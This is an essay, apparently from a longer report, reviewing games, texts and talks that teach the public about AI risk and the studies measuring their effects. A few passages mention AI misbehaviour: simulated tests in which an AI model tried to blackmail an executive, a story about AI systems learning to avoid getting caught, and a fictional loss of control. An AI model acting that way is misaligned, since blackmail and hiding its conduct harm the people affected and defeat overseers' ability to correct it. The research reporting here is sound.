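A human facilitator in a role-play can respond to almost anything, while a computer strategy game can only respond in ways its programmers planned for. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes the early development of the game that became *Intelligence Rising*. For the first two years, players chose their own roles and could try any action they liked, such as breaking up a technology company or recruiting another country's researchers. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers, so the result depended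 heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works.

A more structured version gave eight players fixed roles: the presidents and defence chiefs of the United States and China, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. Each organisation has a limited amount of "talent", which its players assign to research or products. They roll one die for each unit of talent on a project, so adding talent makes success more likely but never certain. Earlier technologies unlock later ones. A "world chaos" measure represents the instability that AI causes, including the possibility that excitement about AI will distract governments from problems such as inequality.

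These rules represent scarcity, secrecy and bargaining between governments and companies, none of which appears in a table with two players and two choices. The game still simplifies a great deal. The players are presidents and executives, so ordinary citizens have no role, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the game neglects people with less power. The game also assumes fast technological progress, partly because drama keeps players engaged and partly because the politics of 2100 are hard to role-play. The facilitators stress this assumption after every game.

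A typical game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it don't work, and that people who play online tend to lose interest or answer emails.

The published evidence comes mainly from the people who run the games. After more than 30 events, Avin and colleagues reported that most players were interested in playing again. In almost every game, players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced technology, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 games. According to Axios, they found that companies tended to emphasise safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and that governments that fell behind sometimes used military force to stop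 whoever was ahead.

These observations describe what people did during a game and don't measure what they learned from it. A player who raced to the end may have left with a better understanding of races, or may just have enjoyed winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report only the facilitators' impressions of how the game affected players, and facilitators who have spent years on a game have reason to hope that it works. The observations are also weak evidence about real companies, because the designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and a team that delays its release in a session of a few hours may never get another chance to release.

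### *We Need to Talk*

CivAI's *We Need to Talk* is partly a game and partly a demonstration of what AI can do now. The player speaks aloud to AI characters and tries to persuade them to make the right decision. Some characters want something personal, such as money or a way to avoid rehab. In the storyline *The Orion Project*, people lose control of a superhuman AI. In its fourth episode, the player talks to the chief executive of BrainAI, who has realised that his system might be dangerous. He is reluctant to pause development, which seems the obvious choice, because he doesn't want to upset his board or fall behind his competitors, and he wants to lead what he sees as humanity's greatest achievement.

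Here the player has to answer someone who describes the pressures of a race and gives in to them, rather than feeling those pressures directly as in the earlier examples. Ruth could learn how reasonable a dangerous decision may sound to the person making it, which she couldn't learn from a payoff table. She might also be unable to think of a good reply. CivAI intends this, because it wants players to see that the right decision is often unclear.

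The demonstration supports some of CivAI's claims much better than others. A player who hears an AI system argue, laugh and cry in a convincing voice has direct evidence that AI systems can do this. But CivAI explains that it made the AI act as if it had goals, so a character who refuses to go to rehab shows that a system can play a stubborn person. It isn't evidence that AI systems develop wishes of their own. The loss of control in *The Orion Project* is fiction, and CivAI calls it "one possible AI future".

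Players hear the real voice and the invented story together and may not keep them apart, so a convincing voice could make an uncertain story feel more likely. This is a particular risk for a game whose makers want people to feel the state of AI "at a gut level". CivAI explains its intentions in detail but gives no results from players. A researcher could test what the game teaches by asking players which of its events could happen with today's systems and which the designers made up.

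### Contests for new games

The Future of Life Institute encouraged people to make such games through its 2024 contest *Superintelligence Imagined*, which offered prizes for creative work in any medium that explained what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. The contest drew more than 180 entries, and nine judges awarded a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000 each. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film about television writers who have to make a superintelligence their villain. None of the six winners was a game, but two games were among the seven honourable mentions, which carried no money.

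The most important of the judges' three criteria was how effectively an entry conveyed the risks to its intended audience. The others were scientific accuracy and plausibility, and how easily many people could see and enjoy the work. Under the first criterion, the contest brief suggested that entrants might research their audience, test a prototype and use the feedback, but it didn't require them to show that anyone had learned anything. Nine people who worked in AI or communication judged what would be effective for the public, most of whom work in neither field.

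The judges' comments on *Ctrl+Cmd* show why judging a game is a poor substitute for testing it. Players lead an AI company and balance its progress against the effects on society. One judge enjoyed the game but was confused by the score for "benefit to humanity", because almost every technological advance seemed to lower it. This judge wanted to understand the link between AI projects and harm but could not work it out, so an ordinary player might conclude that technology is bad in general, or ignore the score. Another judge thought the game too time-consuming for people who don't usually play games.

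The other game to get an honourable mention, *This Is Not A Game*, is a quiz. One judge wanted it to explain more after a correct answer. *Not a game*, an online quiz that appears to be the same one, includes a question on whether controlling superintelligent AI will be challenging, impossible or easy. Experts disagree about the answer. The quiz also has a screen that reads "You're dead!" A quiz can test whether Ruth knows what alignment means, but marking her wrong on an open question teaches her the author's opinion.

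Nick made *The Choice Before Us* for a later FLI contest based on an essay by Anthony Aguirre that argues against building human-level AI and superintelligence. The contest, Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, took entries in November 2025 and offered more than $100,000 in prizes: five of $10,000, ten of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500. Its suggested projects included a tycoon-style game that simulates how society handles the development of superintelligence. Aguirre and his colleagues judged entries on how well they engaged with the essay and served the contest's aims, and on their creative quality and accessibility.

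The contest openly rewarded persuasion, since its aims included spreading the essay's ideas and motivating real-world action. Measured learning was again not a criterion. Entrants could earn credit for a plan to distribute their work, and the strongest plans could win an extra $500, but there was no comparable reward for a plan to find out whether players understood the work. The rules also said that an entry should take no more than 20 minutes, a small fraction of the time Gruetzemacher thinks his game needs.

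### When the designer decides that disaster happens

Mike Cook, who created a game-making AI called Angelina, objected that a player whose world ends in the Civilization mod because she built AI too quickly has learned a rule the designer wrote, not how the real world works. In a blog post quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics*, he points out that the rogue AI always takes over unless players prevent it, rather than merely having a chance of doing so. He also worried that players would take the message more seriously because Cambridge's name was attached to it. Rock Paper Shotgun reports that he thought the mod felt more like "a branding activity for the lab" than an effort to inform the public.

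The objection is right that nobody should raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe because they lost a game. But a game can still teach what follows from its assumptions. A pilot can learn what to do when an engine fails from a flight simulator that makes one fail, though not how often engines fail. In the same way, Ruth can learn from the invented race why two sensible people might both hurry towards an outcome neither wants, if hurrying is as dangerous as the table assumes. She would have to look elsewhere for evidence that it is that dangerous.

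This defence only works if players know what the game assumes. CivAI tells people that its story is one of many possible futures, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* tell players that its timeline is fast. Nick's warning that his game isn't a simulation is in the post announcing it, so a relative who receives only a link to the game may never see the warning. Avin responded to a related worry, that the Civilization mod might spread fear, by saying that players also see the tools they have to reduce the risk. Seeing those tools may keep players from despairing, but it doesn't help them judge whether the risk is real.

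Designers can also let players change the assumptions. Suppose Ruth thinks the table exaggerates the danger. She lowers the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 5% when both laboratories hurry, and from 10% to 1% when only one does. Hurrying is still better for each laboratory, but if both hurry they now average 47.5 points, almost as much as the 50 they get from caution, so an agreement to slow down would gain them little. Ruth would see that the case for such an agreement depends on how large the risk is, which people who disagree about AI policy often dispute.

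Some players change much more than a number. *Modding the History of Science* describes a community of Civilization III players who reimagine how science and technology could work in the game. But they are dedicated hobbyists, and most people who open a browser game won't touch the settings. Sliders also don't change the deeper assumptions. Whatever probabilities Ruth sets, the race still has two equally skilled laboratories and no way for careful work to produce a better product.

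A debriefing, or discussion after the game, can also bring out those assumptions. At the end of the early role-plays, the facilitator revealed anything still hidden, and players discussed what had surprised them and recorded any disagreement with how the facilitator decided outcomes. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. A debriefing needs a skilled facilitator and a group willing to stay and talk, which someone playing alone on a phone doesn't have. A browser game could at least finish by listing its main assumptions, identifying the ones experts dispute, and letting the player replay the last decision under a different assumption.

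## What players learn, and how long it lasts

No known randomized trial has tested a game about catastrophic AI risk. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on the game *Intelligence Rising*, reports only the facilitators' impressions. Researchers have studied a few games about more ordinary AI problems, such as biased hiring and surveillance. Stronger evidence comes from classroom games and games about misinformation and climate change.

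### Games about AI

In *Echoes of Algorithm*, the player is a journalist investigating why a company that screens applicants with AI keeps rejecting a highly qualified woman. The player questions a human resources manager, an engineer and the chief executive, who admits the problem only when the player presents the right evidence. The clues show how a system trained on past hiring decisions can repeat their bias. Removing sex and age from the data doesn't solve this, because other details can stand in for them.

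*Exploring algorithmic bias through games* (Li, 2025) tested the game on 42 university students, nearly half of whom studied computer science or a related subject. They filled in a questionnaire just before and just after playing, with no comparison group. Average agreement with six statements about algorithmic bias rose from 3.72 to 4.01 out of 5. Li calls this a knowledge assessment, but one of the statements was "I know what 'systemic bias' means in the context of algorithmic decision-making". A student who only felt more confident after the game would have scored higher.

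The study had one real test question, and about 84% of students correctly recognised that a hiring system might be biased if it preferred applicants who live near the office. Li asked this question only after the game, so we don't know how many students already knew the answer. The questionnaire may also have given the answer away, since one of the six statements mentioned discrimination through commuting distance.

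Attitudes also changed, with the share of students who disagreed that they trusted algorithmic decisions more than human ones rising from 36% before playing to 67% afterwards. After playing, most also said they would question decisions made by AI alone and give feedback if they met an unfair one. Li suggests that the game stimulated this willingness to act, but students weren't asked those questions before playing, so they may already have felt that way.

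*ImaginAItion* (Ma, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a party game for adults who use AI tools without understanding them well. One player attaches adjectives to two nouns, a second tries to make an image generator draw the result, and a third guesses the adjectives from the picture. The first player scores when the guess is wrong, and so gains by looking for the system's weaknesses. For example, "skinny man and muscular woman" is a good choice because image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes about men's and women's bodies.

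In early playtests, people discussed gender bias and thought of better ways to fix a failed request than typing it again. Ma and colleagues had not yet measured any effect, but they planned a before-and-after study of 20 adults. Their questions would test understanding better than Li's, because players would have to write requests that are difficult for an image generator and fix one that had failed.

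*Un jeu à débattre pour sensibiliser à l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Adam and Lauradoux, 2022) describes a French game for secondary schools that includes a vote. Pupils sit on the council of an imaginary city during an epidemic, and a company offers them three AI products: a system that uses cameras and facial recognition to fine people who break health rules, an app that recommends uncrowded places, and a health pass that gives healthier people more access to public places. The pupils play five groups of residents, such as pensioners or shopkeepers. Each group divides five points among the products, and then the groups try to change each other's minds.

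Adam and Lauradoux ran six sessions with 103 pupils and another with about 80 engineering students. The app won three of the pupils' sessions and tied with the cameras for first in a fourth. In one session, the health pass won the first vote with 10 of the 25 points, lost the next two votes to the cameras, and won the last with 13. Two groups that hated the cameras had moved points from the app, which could no longer win, to the pass. They voted tactically, so the result didn't mean they had come to like the pass. Pupils also spoke for the residents they were playing rather than for themselves, and nobody tested their knowledge before or after the session.

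The sessions revealed that pupils generally assumed the technologies would never make mistakes. They saw the cameras and the health pass as intrusive but underestimated the risks of recommendation algorithms, which they already used on social media. Some engineering students complained that none of the products was good, evidently mistaking the point Adam and Lauradoux wanted to make for a flaw in the game's design.

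### Effect sizes and ordinary teaching

Studies of games use many different tests, so researchers convert the results to a common unit called the standardized effect size. Suppose 100 people learn about AI regulation from a game and average 53 points on a test, while another 100 have an ordinary lesson and average 50. In both groups the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 10 points. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

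d = (53 − 50) / 10 = 0.3

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average player did better than about 62% of the people who had the lesson, and a randomly chosen player would beat a randomly chosen person from the lesson about 58% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%. An effect of this size is useful to a teacher with thousands of pupils, but it would be hard to notice in any one pupil.

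The effect size depends on which standard deviation is used. Li reports 0.56 for the 0.29-point rise in students' self-rated knowledge, which matches dividing the rise by the standard deviation of the students' changes. Dividing it by the standard deviation of their scores gives about 0.42. Both figures may include the effect of answering the same questions twice as well as the effect of the game.

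Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that people learned more from games than from other teaching. *A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) found that serious games had an advantage of 0.29 standard deviations for learning and 0.36 for how much people remembered later. *Digital Games, Design, and Learning* (Clark, Tanner-Smith and Killingsworth, 2016) combined 57 studies of school and university students and found an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations over teaching without a game.

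These results are good evidence that a well-made game can teach, but weaker evidence that games engage people who find other formats dull. Wouters and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage in motivation (d = 0.26). Pupils also usually play an educational game because a teacher asks them to, whereas Ruth can close her nephew's link after a minute.

### Learning to spot manipulation

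Researchers have run more randomized trials on games about misinformation than on games about AI. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, players build a fake news empire and win followers by using six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. The developers call this inoculation because, as with a vaccine, players get a weak dose of manipulation and learn how it works before they encounter it in real life.

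The first study had no control group. Its participants, about 15,000 people who had chosen to play, rated a few posts at the start and end of the game. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) later reported a randomized trial of nearly 200 paid participants. Half played *Bad News* and half played Tetris, and all rated the reliability of 18 invented fake posts from 1 to 7 before and after playing.

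The average rating fell by 0.45 points among the *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among the Tetris players. The difference of 0.36 points gives an effect size of 0.60. This is about twice the advantage over ordinary teaching in the two meta-analyses, but Tetris is an easier comparison than ordinary teaching because it teaches nothing about fake news. The effect varied by technique, from 0.14 for posts that stir up hostility between groups to 0.58 for posts that discredit opponents.

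Players also became more confident in their ratings. Basol and colleagues found this reassuring because confidence rose only among people whose ratings moved in the right direction. But every post in the test was fake, so a lower rating always counted as an improvement, even from a player who had started to distrust everything. Such a player might also have felt more confident.

Later games give players more freedom. *Breaking the News* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two players during an outbreak of a fictional virus. One promotes an unproven remedy, and the other plays a journalist who tries to correct the claims. Both write their own messages, and a language model plays five citizens who decide whom to trust. Tang and colleagues questioned 47 players before and after the game and found that they got better at identifying misinformation. Writing freely may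 make players think harder than choosing from a menu does, but the study had no comparison group and couldn't test this.

### How quickly the effect fades

A campaigner who releases a game in October needs its effect to last until November. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the game *Bad News* with 674 participants. The effect size was 0.78 immediately after the game. After nine days it was 0.24, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.061). After 29 days there was no clear effect, although the data were too weak to rule out a small one.

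If the effect kept shrinking at the rate it did in the first nine days, it would halve about every five days, and only about 0.02 would remain a month after playing. The nine-day estimate is uncertain, however, and the true effect at nine days could plausibly have been as high as 0.50. Even then, the effect would halve about every two weeks, and about 0.19, only a quarter of the original effect, would remain after a month.

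The same paper includes trials of a text and a short video:

| Format | What people judged afterwards | Effect at once | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on scientists' agreement about climate change | How far scientists agree | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| *Bad News*, on six manipulation techniques | How reliable misleading posts are | 0.78 | No clear effect |
| Video on emotional language | Which posts are manipulative | 0.30 | 0.23 |

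Differences in content may explain why games look like the least durable format in the table. Readers of the text learned one fact and answered a question about it, while *Bad News* players learned six techniques and had to recognise them in posts they had never seen, which is harder. Maertens and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a text's effect faded faster than a game's when both taught techniques. Their video results are also less consistent than they look in the table, because elsewhere in the paper they report that the video's effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

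Maertens and colleagues also tested boosters, short reminders given about ten days after the first session. Some people reread the climate text as a booster. A month after the first reading, the effect was 0.48 for them and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but this difference could have been due to chance. A second *Bad News* session helped players remember the first, but did not clearly improve how they judged posts at 29 days.

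The video trial compared two booster videos. One explained again how to spot emotional manipulation, while the other warned people about the threat of misinformation without repeating how to recognise it. A month after the original video, the effect was 0.44 in the group that saw the explanation, 0.26 in the group that saw the warning and 0.23 in the group that got no booster. The margins of error overlap, but across the trials, what people remembered consistently predicted the lasting effect better than how motivated they felt. A campaigner following up an AI game may therefore preserve more of its effect by repeating what it taught than by sending another frightening message.

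Testing people can act as a booster, because answering questions makes them recall what they learned. *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* describes three earlier experiments in which a total of 515 people played either *Bad News* or Tetris. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefit lasted three months in people who were tested repeatedly, but wore off within two months without further intervention. In *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) used a game and a video in two studies with more than 1,100 participants. As the title indicates, even a single test straight after the lesson can prolong its effect.

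Repeated testing makes it easy to overestimate how long a game's effect lasts in ordinary life. If a researcher tests the same players after an hour, a week and a month, the first two tests refresh their memory before the last one, whereas Ruth, playing at home, gets no such reminders. A better design would randomly assign some players to take their first test a month after the game.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

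A player who learns to distrust fake posts may also start to distrust true ones. Suppose Ruth reads 100 true posts and 100 false ones before playing a game. The table shows two ways she might change:

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| After, with better judgement | 70 | 25 | 145 |
| After, with more suspicion | 55 | 25 | 130 |

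In both cases she believes 15 fewer false posts, but in the last row she also believes 15 fewer true ones, so she is no better at telling them apart. A test that contains only fake posts, like the one in the Tetris trial, can't distinguish between these outcomes. Basol and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether players had become better at detecting real news.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a statistical method that separately measures players' ability to tell true from false and their general tendency to answer "false". When the true and fake items were comparable, neither game improved players' ability to tell them apart. Players became more likely to call any item false, as Ruth does in the last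 row.

The developers reply that the games are meant to teach players to spot manipulation techniques. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* explains that researchers chose the test posts mainly for whether they used such a technique, so a misleading post might contain some truth. By this standard, players who rate a true but manipulative post as less reliable have learned what the games are meant to teach. The developers have also tried to improve the games. Leder and colleagues (2024) reported in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions* that players told manipulative and neutral posts apart better when they also did an exercise that corrected their answers.

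The reply is a reasonable defence of what *Bad News* teaches, but voters need to do more than recognise manipulation. A post claiming that AI could kill everyone uses emotional language whether or not it is true, and a company's calm statement that its system is safe may be false even though it uses none of the six techniques. Ruth would need to know something about AI to judge either claim. A general habit of suspicion could also lead her to dismiss a justified warning.

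*Echoes of Algorithm* has a similar problem. Li counted lower trust in algorithms as greater sensitivity to unfairness, but the study didn't ask students to tell a biased hiring system from a fair one. A designer of an AI safety game could avoid this by asking players to judge claims that overstate the danger as well as claims that understate it, because someone who had only become more worried would accept the exaggerated ones.

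### World Climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than fake news does, because with both, a country that acts alone bears the cost while others share the benefit. In the role-play World Climate, participants act as delegates to United Nations climate negotiations and agree on what each group of countries will do about its emissions. A computer model called C-ROADS then calculates how much the planet would warm. The first agreement usually doesn't limit warming enough, so the delegates negotiate again.

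*Combining Role-Play with Interactive Simulation to Motivate Informed Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Participants' knowledge of climate change increased, as did their sense of urgency and hope, their desire to learn more and their intention to act. The gains were just as large among Americans who opposed regulation of free markets, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach voters like Ruth, who distrusts the government. But the sessions had no comparison group, and intentions reported at the end of an absorbing event may fade within a week.

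People whose sense of urgency grew more also tended to become more willing to act, but people whose knowledge grew more did not. This suggests that World Climate motivated people through how it made them feel rather than through the facts they learned, so informing players may not be enough to make them support better policy. But the result is only a correlation, and people may have needed some knowledge before they could feel the urgency. The increase in hope may have helped too, since fear alone can lead to denial.

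World Climate uses C-ROADS, a climate model based on physical science that researchers can check against measurements, so players who see their agreement fail have learned something about the real climate. AI safety games have no such model, so they can create the same sense of urgency with much weaker grounds.

Other climate games have been evaluated less rigorously. Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 players of their own game, *ClimarisQ*, in which a policymaker must keep the environment, the budget and public approval from collapsing. The players had volunteered to answer, and many already knew a lot about climate change. They rated the scientific content at 4.4 out of 5, but most said the game had not substantially changed their everyday life. Many learned no new facts, though several said they better understood how hard the trade-offs were. Understanding trade-offs is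 also learning, but a researcher would need to give players a new dilemma to test for it.

### What carries the learning

Players may learn just as much from the information in a game without playing it. Trials comparing *Bad News* with Tetris show that it has more effect than a game on an unrelated subject, but they don't show whether a one-page list of the six techniques would have worked as well. Basol and colleagues noted that they lacked a comparison activity that made similar mental demands on participants.

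A researcher has to keep the content the same to isolate the effect of interactivity. One group could play an AI safety game while another watches a recording of someone else playing it. Both would see the same events and explanations, but only the first would make decisions. A third group could read the same material. If all three did equally well on a later test, any advantage of the game would have to come from reaching more people.

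Clark and colleagues combined 20 studies that compared a standard game with a version that had extra learning features, and found an advantage of 0.34 for the improved version. Games have about the same advantage over teaching without them, so the design of a game may matter as much as the decision to make one. Wouters and colleagues found larger gains when games came with other teaching, when people played more than once and when they played in groups. These three findings come from comparing different studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

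Of the game features studied, repetition has the best support. Reminders and tests have preserved effects in randomized experiments, although the second session of *Bad News* did not clearly do so. Feedback that corrects players' answers also looks promising, particularly against general suspicion. The benefit of active choice is less certain. McGuire, who proposed the 13 steps of persuasion, predicted that people would resist persuasion better after producing their own counterarguments, but the trials of *Bad News* did not compare playing the game with receiving the same lesson passively.

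There is little direct evidence that debriefing helps players learn. Adam and Lauradoux argue that pupils need a discussion after playing and debating, to connect the imaginary city with real technology. Their experience makes this plausible, because pupils who had assumed that facial recognition never fails could easily have kept believing it if a moderator had not raised the subject. But every session included a debriefing, so there was no comparison group without one. Similarly, World Climate combines a role-play, a simulation and a discussion, and the surveys can't show which of them produced the gains.

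A designer of an AI safety game could apply the better-supported findings with little effort. The game could ask players what a safety audit checks, correct wrong answers and explain why they are wrong. It could ask again a few levels later about a different company and system. A reminder a week or two later, with another question about audits, would probably do more to preserve that knowledge than a second warning about catastrophe. The designer would need a way to contact players, though, and many people who open a free browser game will not leave an email address.

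## What talks, texts and discussion do to opinions about AI risk

Campaigners who can't afford to build a game can still write articles, give talks or organise discussions. Researchers have tested texts about catastrophic AI risk on thousands of people. Most of these studies asked people how dangerous they thought AI was, but few tested whether they understood why it might be dangerous.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

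Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

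One group saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short introductory text. A second group saw five about AI's present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content rather than tone.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are small changes, but the headlines took very little time to read. Ratings of present harms changed less consistently:

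| Rating of present harms | Effect of extinction headlines, earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look statistically significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the only clear effect in the table is the first, a rise in concern. The fall of 0.42, which would have supported the critics, narrowly missed the usual threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not reappear in the third experiment.

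This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But the critics also worry about newspaper space and politicians' time, which are limited. A legislature may have time for only one bill, even if people rate both dangers nine out of ten in a survey.

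The participants also answered right after reading, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and gave some the chance to sign a petition for responsible AI development. But their article focuses on risk ratings, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines led anyone to support a policy or sign the petition.

### What a longer briefing changes

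In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Betty Li Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. Americans recruited online between January and May 2026 read a seven- or eight-page briefing made up of excerpts from three articles. The briefings covered either large language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of the briefings used human-like wording, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half covered the same material in plainer language, such as "the mechanisms behind them".

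A fifth briefing, which the researchers called Doomsday, warned of severe dangers. It included an overview of catastrophic risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report on simulated tests in which an AI model tried to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right, which left 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the Doomsday briefing.

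Human-like wording made no detectable difference to opinions about loss of control or safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated from Bayes factors that their results on loss of control were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had an effect of the size they considered plausible. For safety testing, the figure was about eight. For language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive. A campaigner who says that a model "wants" something may still mislead readers about how it works, but the wording probably won't change their concern much in one sitting.

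The warnings in the Doomsday briefing had more effect. Its readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe and took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. They also described a chatbot in more human terms when asked to write about one. The result for loss of control was inconclusive, but the raw averages, on five-point scales, suggest a reason:

| Briefing | Humans may lose control of AI (before → after) | Testing can make AI safe (before → after) |
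|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 → 2.88 | 2.14 → 2.32 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 → 2.81 | 2.07 → 2.34 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 → 2.44 | 2.22 → 2.38 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 → 2.49 | 2.33 → 2.46 |
| Doomsday | 3.21 → 3.07 | 2.17 → 1.85 |

Agreement that humans may lose control of AI fell after every briefing, even the one full of warnings, probably because the questions changed. Before the briefings, people judged mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they judged more extreme ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced systems off. Someone could agree with the mild statements and reject the extreme ones without having changed their mind.

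It is fairer to compare the groups' answers to the second set of questions, since all five groups started at almost the same level. Doomsday readers averaged 3.07, compared with about 2.85 for people who read about language models and 2.47 for those who read about recommendation systems. So the warnings may well have made people more worried about loss of control than a neutral text would have. But Hou and colleagues treated the Doomsday briefing as a separate before-and-after test and did not report this comparison, and 97 readers is a small group.

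The fall in confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners who want the law to require testing. Someone who reads that AI systems may deceive their testers might demand stricter tests, or might decide that testing is pointless and lose interest in the law. The questionnaire had no question on whether testing should be compulsory, so the experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

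### Four texts with similar results

Wilson's pilot study compared four ways of arguing for the same conclusion, and 79% of its 100 readers reported more concern. One text reported what experts fear, and another explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally. The third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but cannot tell an honest applicant from a schemer. The last was a story about companies that train away visible misbehaviour until their AI systems learn to avoid getting caught.

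The story had the highest averages on Wilson's scales, at 1.88 for concern and 2.04 for support for regulation. The text on literal goals had the lowest, at 1.24 and 1.60. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant, but this does not show that they worked about equally well.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because no group read an unrelated text. The four averages would be similar if every text raised concern equally, but they would also be similar if no text had any effect and most readers gave the answer they thought Wilson hoped for.

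The result doesn't show that the texts were equal, either. Each had only 25 readers. If one text truly beat another by half a standard deviation, which would matter to a campaigner, a comparison of two groups that small would miss the difference more than half the time. Wilson planned larger studies for this reason but later ran workshops for the public instead.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for about 35, and audience questions took another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to interpret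 human values.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports on an event that about 180 people attended. Of these, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one afterward and six gave a lower one.

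People who knew less beforehand changed more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The result in the expert row comes from just two people who lowered their estimates, so it doesn't show that experts find the case less convincing.

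The results for newcomers look encouraging for campaigners, since most voters probably know little about these arguments, but newcomers who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual. Before the talk, the whole audience's median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The event had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the change came from the talk.

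Kestin and Soares measured familiarity only after the event, which adds another doubt. Someone who had just heard a striking argument for the first time might decide they had known only a little, while someone unimpressed might feel they had heard it all before. That could produce part of the pattern in the table even if both had started out knowing the same amount.

Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as consistent with people updating their beliefs after gaining clarity. A persuasive talk could have the same effect whether or not its argument was sound, and the survey didn't test whether anyone could explain the argument. The speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, so both had an interest in its success. They discuss self-selection and social pressure among its limitations.

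Support for treating AI extinction risk as a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Nearly everyone agreed before the event, so it had few people to convert and mostly strengthened existing views. That might still make the issue more salient to them if the effect lasted.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Some campaigners who worry about an AI catastrophe think they should mostly talk to the public about other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people and that campaigns should start with jobs, children and relationships. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI risk.

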